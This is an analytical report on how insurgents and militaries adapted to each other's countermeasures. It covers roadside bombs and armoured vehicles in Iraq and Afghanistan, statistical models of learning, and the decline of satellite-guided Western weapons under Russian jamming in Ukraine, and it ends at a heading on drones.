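On 3 August 2005, the day Dutton reported that his jammers had failed, a bomb buried in the road exploded beneath a 26-ton American troop carrier near Haditha, in western Iraq, killing 14 Marines and their interpreter. Atkinson (2007), in *You can't armor your way out of this problem*, called it the deadliest roadside bomb that American troops had met in Iraq.

Until then the Americans had some reason to think that their armour and other defences were working. Bombers were attacking about every 48 minutes in 2005, twice as often as the year before, but casualties were rising more slowly than the number of bombs. Haditha showed them that a buried bomb could destroy any combat vehicle they had.

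Over the next year, buried-bomb attacks in the Marines' sector of western Iraq rose from a few a month to an average of four a day, a 24- to 40-fold increase if "a few" means three to five. By early summer 2007, according to Atkinson, buried bombs were killing more American troops in Iraq than all other roadside bombs combined.

The bombers already had this method before Haditha, so the year is a rough measure of how long many separate cells took to adopt it on a large scale after one very visible success, not of how long it took to invent. Atkinson wrote that Haditha was "a light-bulb moment for insurgents". The timing fits that, but the attack counts cannot show why each cell changed its methods, and some may have been responding to the heavier armour on American vehicles before August 2005.

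The British went through a similar cycle with the Warrior. In April 2005 government scientists recommended another layer of armour against EFPs. The Army made an urgent request for it on 22 July, and the first vehicles had it in September, about five months after the recommendation and two after the request.

The next serious failure came on 27 December 2006, when a bomb penetrated a Warrior and injured seven people. The military headquarters in Britain told the Defence Secretary that the attacks of that winter were the first to penetrate a Warrior. This suggests that the added armour worked for about 15 months, but the bombers did not necessarily need that long to find a way to defeat it, because they had been using larger EFPs in the south since July 2005. For much of those 15 months they had easier targets, and the headquarters thought they were attacking Warriors more because the British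 were using them more, in place of the Snatch.

The Army asked for two more armour upgrades and expected them by the end of April 2007. On 5 April a bomb exploded under a Warrior and killed four soldiers and an interpreter. Another buried bomb hit a Challenger 2 tank at about the same time. The Chiefs of Staff heard that the buried bombs were probably a local response to British operations, rather than a method that had simply spread from other parts of Iraq. In June the British commander in the south reported that he was losing armoured vehicles faster than Britain could replace them, at a rate of one every nine days.

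### Vehicles that already existed

A flat-bottomed vehicle takes much of the force of an explosion beneath it, while a V-shaped hull deflects some of that force to the sides. The Americans used V-shaped hulls in their mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, which included the Cougar. The US Marine Corps ordered 28 Cougars in April 2004, 16 months before Haditha, and the US Army placed three orders in May and June 2005 for a version for bomb-disposal teams. By July 2006, British officials understood that the Cougar had survived around 1,000 bomb attacks in Iraq.

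The Americans had a promising vehicle well before buried bombs became their worst problem, but at first they bought it in small numbers and for specialists. Expanding the fleet to the 7,000 or so vehicles that troops had by 2008 took up the longest part of the response.

The British delay is better documented. The Army had used the Snatch, a Land Rover with a protected body, mainly in Northern Ireland, and it was due to leave service in 2002. In September 2003 the ministry decided to send 180 of them to Iraq, where some troops were driving unprotected Land Rovers. The Iraq Inquiry found the decision "fully justifiable" as a stopgap, but said that work on something better should have started then.

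British officials spent years discussing what kind of vehicle they wanted. A strategy paper of October 2004 noted that the lack of agreed numbers and types "continued to stall" the purchase. The Snatch's chassis could not carry much more armour. Between July 2004 and July 2006, 20 of the 44 British personnel killed by hostile action in Iraq died in a Snatch.

On 26 June 2006 the Defence Secretary, Des Browne, announced a review of armoured vehicles. Four weeks later he announced that Britain would buy 100 Cougars, which the British modified and renamed Mastiffs. The first four arrived in Iraq on 30 December, just over five months after he announced the purchase.

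The length of the whole delay depends on the starting point. The Courier's *deadly delay to replace the coffin on wheels* reported that Sir John Chilcot, who chaired the Inquiry, said it took four years from identifying the need for a better vehicle. In January 2002, four and a half years before the order, officials had drafted a request to replace the Snatch, but that was before the invasion, and the project was initially for Northern Ireland. The Inquiry considered the gap in Iraq apparent from the end of 2003. From then, it took about two and a half years to place an order and three years to get the first vehicle to Iraq.

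The ministry's usual measure would have left out nearly all of this delay, because it didn't count the time before somebody made a request. In 2007 the ministry reported that urgent equipment took an average of seven months to enter service after a request was approved. The formal request for the new patrol vehicle, the Mastiff, is dated 19 July 2006, and the vehicle entered service less than six months later, so it looks faster than average.

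Several explanations for the wait have some support. The ministry could not tell the Inquiry who was mainly responsible for noticing what troops lacked. Army leaders were concentrating on a future family of armoured vehicles, and may have feared that a new patrol vehicle would take money from it. Officials also expected troops to leave Iraq sooner than they did, which made an expensive purchase seem less worthwhile. The Inquiry found no evidence that a shortage of money directly prevented the purchase.

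Several officers gave another reason: nothing on the market could replace the Snatch. They were partly right, because the Snatch could drive down narrow streets that a heavier vehicle could not enter, and even in 2010 the ministry was still choosing a light vehicle to replace it. But British bomb-disposal teams had used an early version of the Cougar in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, although the ministry called it "very different" from the version it bought in 2006. In June 2006 ministers were still telling Parliament that troops needed a small, light vehicle, and the ministry's own briefing acknowledged that the July purchase was a significant change of direction. The requirement was the main thing that had changed within that month. Lord Drayson, the minister who pushed the purchase through, accepted that a bigger vehicle could not patrol narrow streets, but thought commanders should be able to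 choose one for other journeys.

The most effective EFPs and very large blast bombs would defeat the Mastiff too, according to the document proposing its purchase. Troops valued it on the main roads, but it was too large to use inside Basra. Only 14 were in Iraq by mid-May 2007, and there were 49 by early October, a month after the British had left their base at Basra Palace for the airport.

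## What bomb records show about how fast each side learned

Memos and interviews give dates for only a few of the countermeasure cycles involving roadside bombs. Casualty lists and military logs cover far more of the bombs, and two groups of researchers used them to estimate how fast insurgents and armies learned. One group counted the days on which insurgents killed coalition troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The other tracked what happened to each bomb in the coalition's records for Afghanistan.

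### A progress curve for fatal days

Factories usually get faster at a job as they repeat it. Engineers describe this with a progress curve, a formula that relates the time a job takes to the number of times people have done it. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, applied the same formula to insurgents, with money from the Pentagon's counter-IED organisation. They defined a fatal day as one on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province. Using a public casualty list that ran to the summer of 2010, they measured the interval between each fatal day and the next, and fitted this curve:

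nth interval = first interval × n^(−b)

The exponent b sets how quickly the intervals shrink. If the first interval is 100 days and b is 0.5, the tenth interval is about 32 days and the hundredth is 10. The province's first ten intervals take about 500 days in total, and its first hundred take just over five years. If b is zero, the intervals stay the same, and if b is negative, they lengthen, which is what the military wants.

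The values of b were scattered around 0.5, from about zero to more than 1. The surprise was that Afghan provinces with a long first interval tended to have a high b, so the places that started quietly escalated fastest. A straight line described the link well (R² = 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

b = 0.91 × log₁₀(first interval in days) − 1.25

The table shows what this line implies for three imaginary provinces.

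| First interval | b | Tenth interval | Hundredth interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.09 | 24 days | 19 days |
| 100 days | 0.57 | 27 days | 7 days |
| 300 days | 1.00 | 30 days | 3 days |

Johnson and colleagues used the line to forecast when later fatal days would occur in Kandahar, Kabul and Farah, based on the first two in each province. They left each province out when fitting the line used to forecast it. The forecasts were fairly close, even years ahead. Fatal days tended to arrive later than forecast as the count rose, which they took as a sign that the military was getting better at disrupting attacks.

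The table also suggests a more mundane explanation for some of the forecasts' success. The line puts the twelfth or thirteenth interval at about 24 days whatever the first interval was, so the violent provinces may just have had similar intervals by then. Part of the link between b and the first interval may even come from the fitting. The line uses the first interval on the fitted curve, which can differ from the first gap in the data. A fitted curve runs through the middle of the points, so if chance makes it start too high, it also has to fall too steeply. That would link a high b to a long first interval even if insurgents in different provinces had no connection to each other. Johnson and colleagues preferred another explanation, that insurgents facing the same enemy copied tactics that had worked elsewhere.

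### The Red Queen explanation

Johnson and colleagues modeled the insurgents as a Red Queen and the military as a slower Blue King, and assumed that fatal days occur more often the further ahead the Queen is. The Red Queen comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where she tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Biologists borrowed the name for species that evolve against each other.

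They then assumed that the Queen's lead grows or shrinks by one step after each fatal day, as if decided by a coin toss. After n tosses, the lead has typically moved √n steps from where it started, so after 100 tosses it has moved about ten steps. If the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead, the intervals between them shrink in proportion to 1/√n. This gives a progress curve with b = 0.5, close to the middle of the values they had found.

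If the military never adapts, the lead grows at every step and b is 1, but if it answers each advance promptly, both the lead and b stay near zero. About half of all coin-toss sequences put the King ahead, which would explain why only nine of Iraq's 18 provinces had enough fatal days to produce a curve.

In the model, luck alone produces a b of 0.5, so b does not necessarily measure how fast the insurgents adapted compared with the military. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is the same whether the insurgents got ahead through luck or clever tactics. The theory also allows any b from zero upwards, so few results could have contradicted it.

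Fatal days can also become more frequent without any learning, because putting more troops on the roads creates more targets. Johnson and colleagues responded that in Iraq, the intervals between fatal days began to lengthen at about the time of the American troop surge. This shows that extra troops do not always bring more fatal days, but troop numbers may still have mattered in Afghanistan. They also found that the Afghan fatal days poorly matched a timeline of battles, elections, troop surges and other events, but a list of events is a bad way to detect a gradual increase in patrols.

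The interval between fatal days also depends on the number of insurgents. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who had studied similar data, said in Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* that the size of the organisation might determine the sequence of attacks. If an insurgency doubles the number of teams laying bombs, it can halve the interval without any team getting better at it.

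*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, objected to the choice of data. For Afghanistan, Johnson and colleagues used about 440 fatal IED attacks, or about 2 percent of the at least 21,000 bombs that exploded or that troops found. For Iraq the share was 1.4 percent. They had left out non-fatal attacks because these happened almost every day, so the intervals between them had no room to shrink. This is a fair reason, but the timing of fatal attacks is still a poor proxy for the bombers' skill, because better armour or faster medical care would lengthen the intervals between deadly days even if the bombers were improving.

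The curves may be more useful for comparisons. According to Scientific American, the version of the study published in *Science* found that insurgents gained an advantage more slowly with IEDs than with other kinds of attack. The researchers inferred that the military adapted better to bombs than to other threats. Changes in troop numbers would distort this comparison less because they would affect both kinds of attack, but a change in how often insurgents chose bombs could still distort it.

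### A model in which each side learns from the other

Six years later, Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2017), in *Insurgent Learning*, used a measure closer to the bomb-makers' work: whether a bomb explodes before someone finds it. They began with a model in which A is the insurgents' attack capability and D is the coalition's capability to defend:

insurgents' chance of success = A ÷ (A + D)

Each side carries over part of its old capability (a fraction α), adds new investment, and learns something from what the other side had in the previous period:

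A now = α × A before + γ × D before + insurgents' investment

D now = α × D before + ρ × A before + coalition's investment

Here γ is how much the insurgents learn from each unit of defence, and ρ is how much the coalition learns from each unit of attack. A new armoured vehicle therefore protects troops immediately, but it also gives the insurgents something to learn from.

Suppose A is 40 and D is 60, so that 40 percent of attacks succeed. If only the coalition doubles its capability, success falls to 25 percent. If both sides double theirs, improve tenfold, or don't improve, it stays at 40 percent. A flat success rate therefore means only that the two sides' capabilities have changed in the same proportion.

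Trebbi and colleagues proved that, in a two-period contest, success stays constant only if ρ ÷ γ equals the square of the ratio of the coalition's resources to the insurgents'. If the coalition has ten times the resources, the insurgents can keep pace while learning only a hundredth as much from each unit of the other side's capability, because they have ten times as much capability to learn from and need only a tenth of the gain to grow by the same proportion.

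When the coalition learns faster than this, the insurgents' success rate in the model surprisingly rises over time. They hold back at first, to avoid teaching the coalition too much, and invest more later. So even a clear trend in the success rate would not directly show which side learned better.

### Nine years of bombs in Afghanistan

Trebbi and colleagues used declassified American military records of 94,679 IED events from January 2006 to November 2014. The bomb exploded in 36,681 of these events, and troops or police found and cleared a planted bomb in another 43,420. The remaining 14,578 were discoveries of bombs or materials in storage. Explosions therefore made up 39 percent of all events, and 46 percent of those in which insurgents had planted a bomb.

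The United States kept spending roughly $4 billion a year on countering IEDs during this period, and it spent another $50 billion on mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan. If this spending had put the coalition ahead of the bomb makers, a smaller share of bombs should have exploded at the end of the period than at the beginning.

The share showed no statistically significant trend in the main analysis. A second statistical method found a small but significant rise, equivalent to a change from 37 to 40 percent over eight years. After the researchers adjusted for location and season, the margin of error for planted bombs allowed for a fall of at most about two percentage points over the whole period.

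The bombs that did explode remained as dangerous to coalition troops as before. If 30 percent of explosions caused casualties in 2006, the estimated trend would put the figure at 32.5 percent in 2014, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The casualty rate for all targets rose a good deal, but mostly because Afghan soldiers and police, who often travelled in ordinary pickup trucks, had replaced coalition troops on the roads.

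Gaps in the records could distort these results. The records omit bombs that exploded unnoticed or are still in the ground. According to the *Appendix for Insurgent Learning*, published with the later journal version, Afghan units may also have concealed some casualties to protect their reputations. If so, their true casualty rate may have risen even faster.

The share of planted bombs that exploded did change when the balance of skill changed. It fell every winter, when nearly all full-time fighters went to Pakistan, and Trebbi and colleagues attribute this to the absence of the best bomb-makers. In Panjwai, a district near Kandahar, it fell from more than half in 2007 to about a quarter by 2012 or 2013. The coalition there had combined its equipment with foot patrols, aid and efforts to win over residents, who could tell soldiers where the bombs were.

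### Rollers and offset plates

The mine roller best illustrates what a flat rate can conceal. Some bombs exploded when a vehicle pressed down on a plate in the road. The coalition responded by pushing a heavy roller ahead of the vehicle, so that the bomb destroyed the fairly cheap roller and spared the crew. The bombers then separated the explosive from the plate, so that it went off under the vehicle when the roller reached the plate. Trebbi and colleagues date this exchange to 2006 and 2007.

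Both sides had learned and changed their equipment, yet the bombers' chance of harming a crew may have ended up about where it started. Similarly, the Taliban responded to metal detectors with bombs that contained little or no metal, and in 2010 the coalition deployed radar to find those.

*Insurgent_Learning_Capstone* (Muthukrishnan 2019), a student project at the University of Chicago, shows the same pattern in the share of bombs that the coalition cleared. Each new method raised the share for a while, but then the gain faded. One would expect this if the Taliban kept adapting, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that neither side was changing.

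*The enemy votes* (Wood, 2018) explains why bomb-makers in Afghanistan could not settle on one best design. If they had all relied on metal parts, for example, the coalition could have concentrated its money on metal detectors. The paper also warns against using any single measure of effectiveness for such varied weapons. Two bombs with the same explosive power pose very different threats to a vehicle whose jammer can block only one of them. A national detonation rate combines all these types of bomb in one figure.

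### Was the spending wasted?

Trebbi and colleagues argue that the spending was not wasted even though the rate stayed flat, because without the spending more bombs would have exploded and more people would have been hurt. They concede they lack the evidence to prove this. The conclusion follows almost automatically from their model, because if the coalition stops investing, its old equipment loses value while the insurgents keep learning.

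Their own data offer a partial test, because some targets had much better protection than others. In the same area and season, an explosion was about 14 percentage points less likely to cause casualties if it hit coalition troops than if it hit Afghan soldiers working with coalition advisers. The likelihood was about 13 points higher still for Afghan soldiers without advisers. Training, routes and tactics probably explain some of the total gap of more than 25 points, but armour probably contributed too.

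So the claim is probably right for the protection of vehicles and crews. That does not mean every programme was worth its price, and the Panjwai results suggest that some of the money might have achieved more if the coalition had spent it on gaining residents' help. Finding bombs also did not put the coalition ahead because, as War on the Rocks' *How the IED Won* points out, the best troops can do against a roadside bomb is restore the situation that existed before someone planted it.

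### Past attacks or game theory

Armies also have to decide how far to trust their own records. *Risk of Using Past to Predict Future* (Dayton, 2009), a master's thesis by a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School, compared two ways of choosing the settings for an active jammer. The hypothetical jammer had 30 watts but needed about 45 to block all 15 kinds of radio trigger it faced, so it had to leave some uncovered.

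One method was to count which triggers the bombers had used recently and choose the single setting that would have worked best against those triggers. The other, which came from game theory, was to switch at random among 14 settings, using each a fixed share of the time. Dayton calculated the shares so that, whichever of the 15 triggers the bombers chose, average damage could not exceed 0.463 on a scale where an unblocked bomb did between 1 and 1.5.

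Dayton then simulated attacks and gave the first method different amounts of data.

| Attacks observed | Damage the planners expected | Damage they suffered | Excess over 0.463 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.592 | 28% |
| 20 | 0.185 | 0.518 | 12% |
| 40 | 0.271 | 0.489 | 6% |
| 80 | 0.328 | 0.477 | 3% |
| 160 | 0.378 | 0.470 | 1.5% |

The game-theoretic mix did better every time, though its advantage shrank from wide after ten attacks to trivial after 160. Planners who relied on recent attacks were also overconfident. After ten attacks, they expected less than a sixth of the damage they went on to suffer.

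No fixed setting could have beaten the mix in this simulation, however, because Dayton's bombers chose triggers at random in the proportions that were best for them. The simulation could only measure the size of the gap. Real bombers had favourite triggers, and a jammer set to block those could well have done better than the mix. But real bombers could also mislead the planners. Dayton imagines them using only garage-door openers for two months and then switching to cell phones, though he calls this extreme and unlikely. He estimated the trigger data from public sources, such as product specifications, not from records of real attacks.

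The pace of the contest also affects the choice. If an area has ten radio-controlled attacks a week, planners need 16 weeks to observe 160 of them. If bombers change triggers every few weeks, most of those observations would be obsolete before anyone could use them. The planners would then be back near the top of the table.

Dayton's mix is also a small exception to the idea that an adapting opponent makes fixed skills useless. Its shares never change, yet bombers who knew them exactly could not push the average damage above 0.463. But the guarantee covers only the 15 triggers on the list, and a new one could get through every time until someone worked out new settings.

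### The missing length of a cycle

None of these studies measured how long one countermeasure cycle took. In the Red Queen model, each fatal day advances time by one step, however many countermeasures the sides have exchanged since the previous fatal day, so a b of 0.5 could describe bombers who changed their methods every week or every year.

The Afghan records give the hour of each event and its location to within a few metres, but Trebbi and colleagues had no comprehensive record of the countermeasures. Suppose each new device cuts the detonation rate from 50 to 40 percent until the bombers find a way around it. If they need four weeks and a new device arrives every eight, the rate averages 45 percent. It also averages 45 percent if they need six months and a new device arrives every year. The nine-year trend is flat in both cases, so it can't show how fast the bombers adapted. Monthly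 figures for a single district might show the slower pattern, but national figures would blur it, because each device, and the bombers' way around it, would reach districts at different times.

To measure the cycle, researchers would need to know what set off each bomb, what protection its target carried, and when that protection arrived. Data on the shift from radio triggers to command wire in Iraq come closer to this, but they date the decline of a whole class of triggers, not a single round of countermeasure and response. For the roller and the offset plate, the dates show only that both appeared within two calendar years.

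## Satellite-guided weapons and Russian jamming in Ukraine

Unlike the bombs in Afghanistan, a few Western weapons in Ukraine have rough dates for the countermeasures against them as well as results, because Ukrainian observers noted how often the weapons hit before and after Russian jamming took effect. The best-known example is Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell whose hit rate supposedly fell from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks. The evidence supports the two percentages fairly well, but probably not the six-week timeframe.

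### Why satellite signals are easy to jam

A receiver for GPS, the American satellite navigation system, works out its position from the signals of at least four satellites. They orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, so their signals are very faint at ground level. By the jamming formula given earlier, distance alone gives a jammer 30 kilometres from the receiver an advantage of (20,200 ÷ 30)², or about 450,000. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, estimated the full advantage in *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. The Zhitel, a Russian jammer, reportedly transmits with ten kilowatts, and on Withington's figures its signal at 30 kilometres is roughly 13 to 25 million times stronger than a satellite's.

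That calculation assumes a clear path between jammer and receiver, which a shell or bomb in flight usually has. Russian jammers point upwards and cover a cone of sky, and any weapon that passes through it may lose the satellite signal.

A transmitter can also imitate satellite signals instead of drowning them out, which is called spoofing. Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, explain that the spoofer sends a stronger signal on the same frequency with a false location and time, from which the receiver calculates its position. A jammed weapon can detect that it has lost the signal and switch to another method, but a spoofed one may keep steering by a false position.

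American forces protect some receivers with M-code, an encrypted GPS signal that is hard to imitate, but a jammer can still overpower it. Dana Goward, who runs an American non-profit that promotes robust navigation, estimated that M-code is about eight times harder to jam than civilian GPS. If that means jamming it takes eight times the power, a jammer that reaches 30 kilometres against civilian GPS would still reach about 11 against M-code.

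Many guided weapons also carry an inertial system, which tracks the weapon's own movements without an outside signal, but its errors build up during the flight. The JDAM, an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, lands within five metres of its target with GPS and within 30 metres on inertial guidance alone.

### Where the six weeks came from

Ukraine received its first Excalibur shells in March 2022, according to The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*, and they began missing in March 2023. *Electronic warfare* (2023), an article in The Economist, reported that weeks then passed without a hit.

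The six-week figure appeared a year later, when Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 13 March 2024. *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024) reported that Excalibur had "a 70% efficiency rate hitting targets" when Ukraine first used it, and 6 percent after six weeks. By May, a post on the blog Isegoria, *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), had repeated the claim.

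Patt credits Jack Watling of RUSI in a footnote. But when Watling and Noah Sylvia published the same two percentages in January 2025, they dated the second to August 2023 and did not mention the six weeks.

Two press reports from May 2024 draw on Ukrainian records. The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian military assessments. The New York Times described research on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that Ukrainian crews fired between December 2022 and August 2023. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* summarised the Times report.

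| Account | Earlier rate | Later rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt | 70% at first use | 6% after six weeks | Hitting the target, not defined further |
| Watling and Sylvia | 70% at first use | 6% by August 2023 | Landing on the intended target |
| The Washington Post | Over 50% in early 2023 | Under 10% some months later | Accurate hits, from direct visual observation |
| Online.UA | 55% at its highest in 2023 | 7% in July and 6% in August 2023 | Confirmed successful strikes |

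These accounts roughly agree on Excalibur's hit rate at the start and at the end. The 70 percent figure probably describes 2022 and the 55 percent figure some month in 2023, so both can be right. Patt's six weeks are hard to reconcile with the other accounts. If they began with the shell's first use in 2022, it could not still have been hitting more than half its targets in early 2023. If they ended in August 2023, the rate would have been 70 percent in late June and then averaged 7 percent over July, although gunners had been complaining since March.

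Six weeks could still be right for one stretch of the front, or if counted from the first serious jamming in March 2023. The Economist describes shells that suddenly stopped working, which suggests that they could fail that quickly in one area. But the time to counter, measured from first use, was about a year.

Russia had already tested new electronic warfare vehicles in Ukraine in 2014 and in Syria in 2015. Two days into the 2022 invasion, however, it had to scale down its jamming on the ground because the jamming was disrupting its own army's communications. Good jammers were also scarce, and Russia kept some at home to protect cities and bases. Later it placed jammers around headquarters and other fixed targets. So Russia probably spent much of that year getting existing equipment to the right places and learning to use it there.

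A shell that lands exactly where the gunners sent it still counts as ineffective if the target was elsewhere. Watling and Sylvia blame most of the early misses on wrong coordinates from the people calling for fire. If bad coordinates caused all the early misses and stayed as common, then jamming cut the success rate of correctly aimed shells from nearly 100 percent to about 9 percent (6 ÷ 70).

The later figures are also less reliable than the earlier ones. According to the Ukrainian assessment, crews fired far fewer shells towards the end, and many of the landings were not observed. If the researchers counted unobserved shells as failures, less observation would lower the success rate even if accuracy stayed the same. This could exaggerate the fall but is unlikely to account for all of it, since gunners gave up on the shell.

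Lost satellite signals may not have been the whole cause. The Ukrainian assessment blamed GPS jamming, but *Electronic warfare* gives jamming of the radar fuze, which tells the shell when to explode, as the more likely cause. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS. That would fit a fuze problem, although no one seems to have established the reason. The same article quoted a Western official in July 2023 who thought Excalibur was hitting its targets again, but the confirmed hit rate that month was 7 percent.

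### What a six-week fall would mean

Suppose Patt's figure is right after all, and that effectiveness fell by the same proportion every week. Then after t weeks:

effectiveness = 70% × (6 ÷ 70)^(t ÷ 6)

The halving time is 6 × ln 2 ÷ ln(70 ÷ 6), or about 1.7 weeks, so Excalibur would have dropped to 35 percent after 12 days and to 17.5 percent after 24.

Two data points cannot show that this happened, because many different curves pass through both. Suppose Ukrainian gunners fired 100 shells a week for those six weeks. A steady exponential decline would have produced about 156 hits, while a straight-line decline of just under 11 percentage points a week would have produced 228. If the shell had worked normally until the last day and then failed, the total would have been about 420, and if it had failed after the first week, 100. These differences would matter a great deal to a commander planning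 an offensive.

The shape of the decline also depends on how the Russians introduced jamming. One jammer that covers a whole sector produces a sudden drop. If jammers arrive a few at a time, the average falls gradually, even though each shell either encounters jamming or doesn't.

The slower Ukrainian figures give a halving time of about nine weeks, if the hit rate fell steadily from 55 percent in January 2023 to 6 percent in August. That is five times as long as Patt's figures give, but it has the same weakness, and the January starting point is doubtful. According to research described by the New York Times, each hit cost $300,000 in January and $1.9 million in August. At one point only one shell in 19 hit, which implies a price of $100,000 a shell if each hit then cost $1.9 million. At that price, a hit in January would have taken three shells, a rate of 33 percent, so the 55 percent may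 have come in a later month.

The July and August figures are hard to reconcile with continued halving every 1.7 weeks. At that rate, 7 percent in July would have fallen to about 1 percent a month later. It fell only to 6 percent, so the decline had nearly stopped by then.

### A bomb that recovered

The JDAM went through a quicker cycle and stayed in use. In February 2023, Ukraine introduced a version that can glide up to 80 kilometres, which surprised the Russians. The Ukrainian assessments found that within weeks, jamming was making bombs miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. According to leaked Pentagon documents from that spring, four of nine strikes may have missed because of jamming.

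The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance systems in May, about three months after the bomb's introduction. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached a low in July. Russia had taken weeks to counter the original bomb, and it needed roughly two months to erode the benefit of the improved guidance.

The repair was apparently modest. According to *Electronic warfare*, it ensured that the bomb had a good GPS signal before it left the aircraft. A poor signal before release may also explain the largest misses, which were far beyond the 30 metres that the inertial system should allow. An inertial system can only track movement from a known starting point, so a bomb that starts with a false position carries that error to the ground.

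Even with these setbacks, more than 60 percent of the bombs hit over much of the year, and Ukraine was still using them in May 2024. Withington judged in June 2023 that jamming put the JDAM's accuracy at risk but did not stop it from working. The simple calculation at the start of this report treats a weapon as fully effective until it is countered and useless afterward, so it would have counted the bomb as useless for much of a year in which it usually hit.

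Whether a less accurate weapon is still worth using depends on the target and the alternatives. A large bomb that lands 30 metres away can still wreck a supply depot, but a Ukrainian official said that a rocket that misses a pontoon bridge by ten metres "ends up in the water". When the Excalibur shell's hit rate fell from 55 percent to 6 percent, the number of shells needed per hit rose from about two to about 17. Each one also required special calculations and programming that an ordinary shell did not. Crews had little reason to keep using Excalibur, and Ukraine's military abandoned it in 2023.

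### Rockets and small bombs

HIMARS, an American truck-mounted launcher, and its GMLRS guided rockets reached Ukraine in the summer of 2022 and destroyed many Russian ammunition depots and command posts. One senior Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that jamming made HIMARS "completely ineffective" in the second year. The Post also reported that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, although jamming could make them miss by 15 metres or more. The official was probably describing the worst periods, or the waste of expensive rockets on minor targets.

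Later figures look much worse. According to RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), which used data from the Ukrainian armed forces, the GMLRS hit rate fell from close to 70 percent in 2022 to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and was often close to 8 percent in 2025. These numbers resemble Excalibur's, but RUSI attributes the fall mainly to Russian air defences, which learned to track the rockets and shoot them down. A rocket that is shot down counts as a failure even if its satellite signal was good. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* adds that electronic warfare still matters a good deal against rockets near the front. Nobody has published how much of the fall each cause explains.

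RUSI also found that the rates could recover when Ukraine combined the right weapons with good intelligence and its own electronic warfare. This took preparation, so Ukraine struck less often and left many targets alone.

The small-diameter bomb shows how much a weapon's performance can depend on its launcher. Ukraine received the version dropped from aircraft, the GBU-39, in November 2023, and nearly 90 percent hit their targets. The Ukrainian documents credited the bomb's small size, which makes it hard to detect and intercept. That better explains why few were shot down than why jamming had so little effect. A version adapted for launch from the ground, the GLSDB, did badly in Ukraine. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said an adapted weapon had failed because of jamming and other tactical and logistical problems. Outside experts identified it as the GLSDB. LaPlante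 said soldiers fighting for their lives will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside".

The Americans were working on changes by spring 2024. In March 2025, they planned to send the GLSDB again, in place of a dwindling stock of longer-range ATACMS missiles, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Shell shock* (2025). The plan suggests that Washington thought the problems were fixed, but it doesn't show that the new version hit its targets.

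| Weapon | Time until a sharp decline | Main response | Latest position, with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur | About 12 months | United States stopped deliveries in late 2023 | Abandoned by Ukraine (May 2024) |
| JDAM | Weeks | Improved guidance after about three months | Still in use (May 2024) |
| GMLRS | Six to 18 months | Strikes on jammers first, extra positioning equipment | Often about 8% hits, mainly because of air defence (2025) |
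| GLSDB | Poor from the start | Modifications lasting about a year | Deliveries planned again (March 2025) |

Weapons that relied less on satellites had other problems. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile compares the ground below with a stored map, which makes it less vulnerable to jamming, but by 2025 Russian air defences were often intercepting more than half of them. In 2024 Ukrainian officials expected whatever was working then to become much less effective within a year. Patt testified that a new weapon's peak effectiveness lasts only about two weeks, but did not say which weapons that figure was based on.

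### From the front to the factory

In Iraq, the engineers who wrote new jammer settings worked for the same military as the troops who used them. Ukraine had to get fixes from foreign companies, usually through a foreign government. A crew first had to notice that a weapon was missing its targets and rule out bad coordinates or a faulty fuze. The report then went up through the Ukrainian command to the Pentagon and on to the manufacturer, whose engineers needed enough data to reproduce the problem. After testing, the fix had to come back the same way.

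Ukraine's command wrote the assessments that the Washington Post obtained between autumn 2023 and April 2024, partly hoping to get direct contact with manufacturers. By then Excalibur had been failing for at least six months. A senior Ukrainian official complained that Washington had not responded to feedback on the shell. An American defence official denied that bureaucracy had caused delays and said solutions sometimes came within hours or days, but gave no examples. Ukraine's defence ministry said it also communicated directly with the manufacturers.

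Both officials had reasons for saying what they did, and the JDAM repair, which took about three months, doesn't fit either account very well. The difference between the JDAM and Excalibur may also have had more to do with engineering than with bureaucracy. Getting a good signal before a bomb leaves an aircraft is a smaller change than making a shell designed in the 1990s resist a powerful jammer.

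Delay still has structural causes. Clark, Crone and Patt argue in *The Quick and the Dead* that in the American system, reviews of classified information add weeks, moving money adds months and formal approvals add years. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought that many Western defence companies lacked the urgency of Russian ones. Ukraine could not simply do the work itself, partly because export controls cover M-code receivers and the details of the JDAM's satellite receiver are classified.

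According to Patt, Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers achieved about 50 percent "efficiency", while units that relied on companies to change their software achieved barely 20 percent. Patt did not define efficiency, and the units with programmers may have been better in other ways, but the gap is in the expected direction.

Patt also described software as fluid while programmers work on it and "brittle and frozen" once it is in use. An AI model with frozen weights is in a similar position. HIMARS crews could not rewrite their guidance software either, but they could sometimes work around the jamming by destroying a known jammer with a drone before firing, which restored accuracy in some cases. A RAND engineer suggested changing the time and place of launch. In January 2024 Ukraine's command asked for older, unguided cluster rockets, which have no satellite receiver to jam and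 scatter enough small bombs to make up for a poor aim.

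## Small attack drones in Ukraine: radio links, jammers and fibre-optic cable

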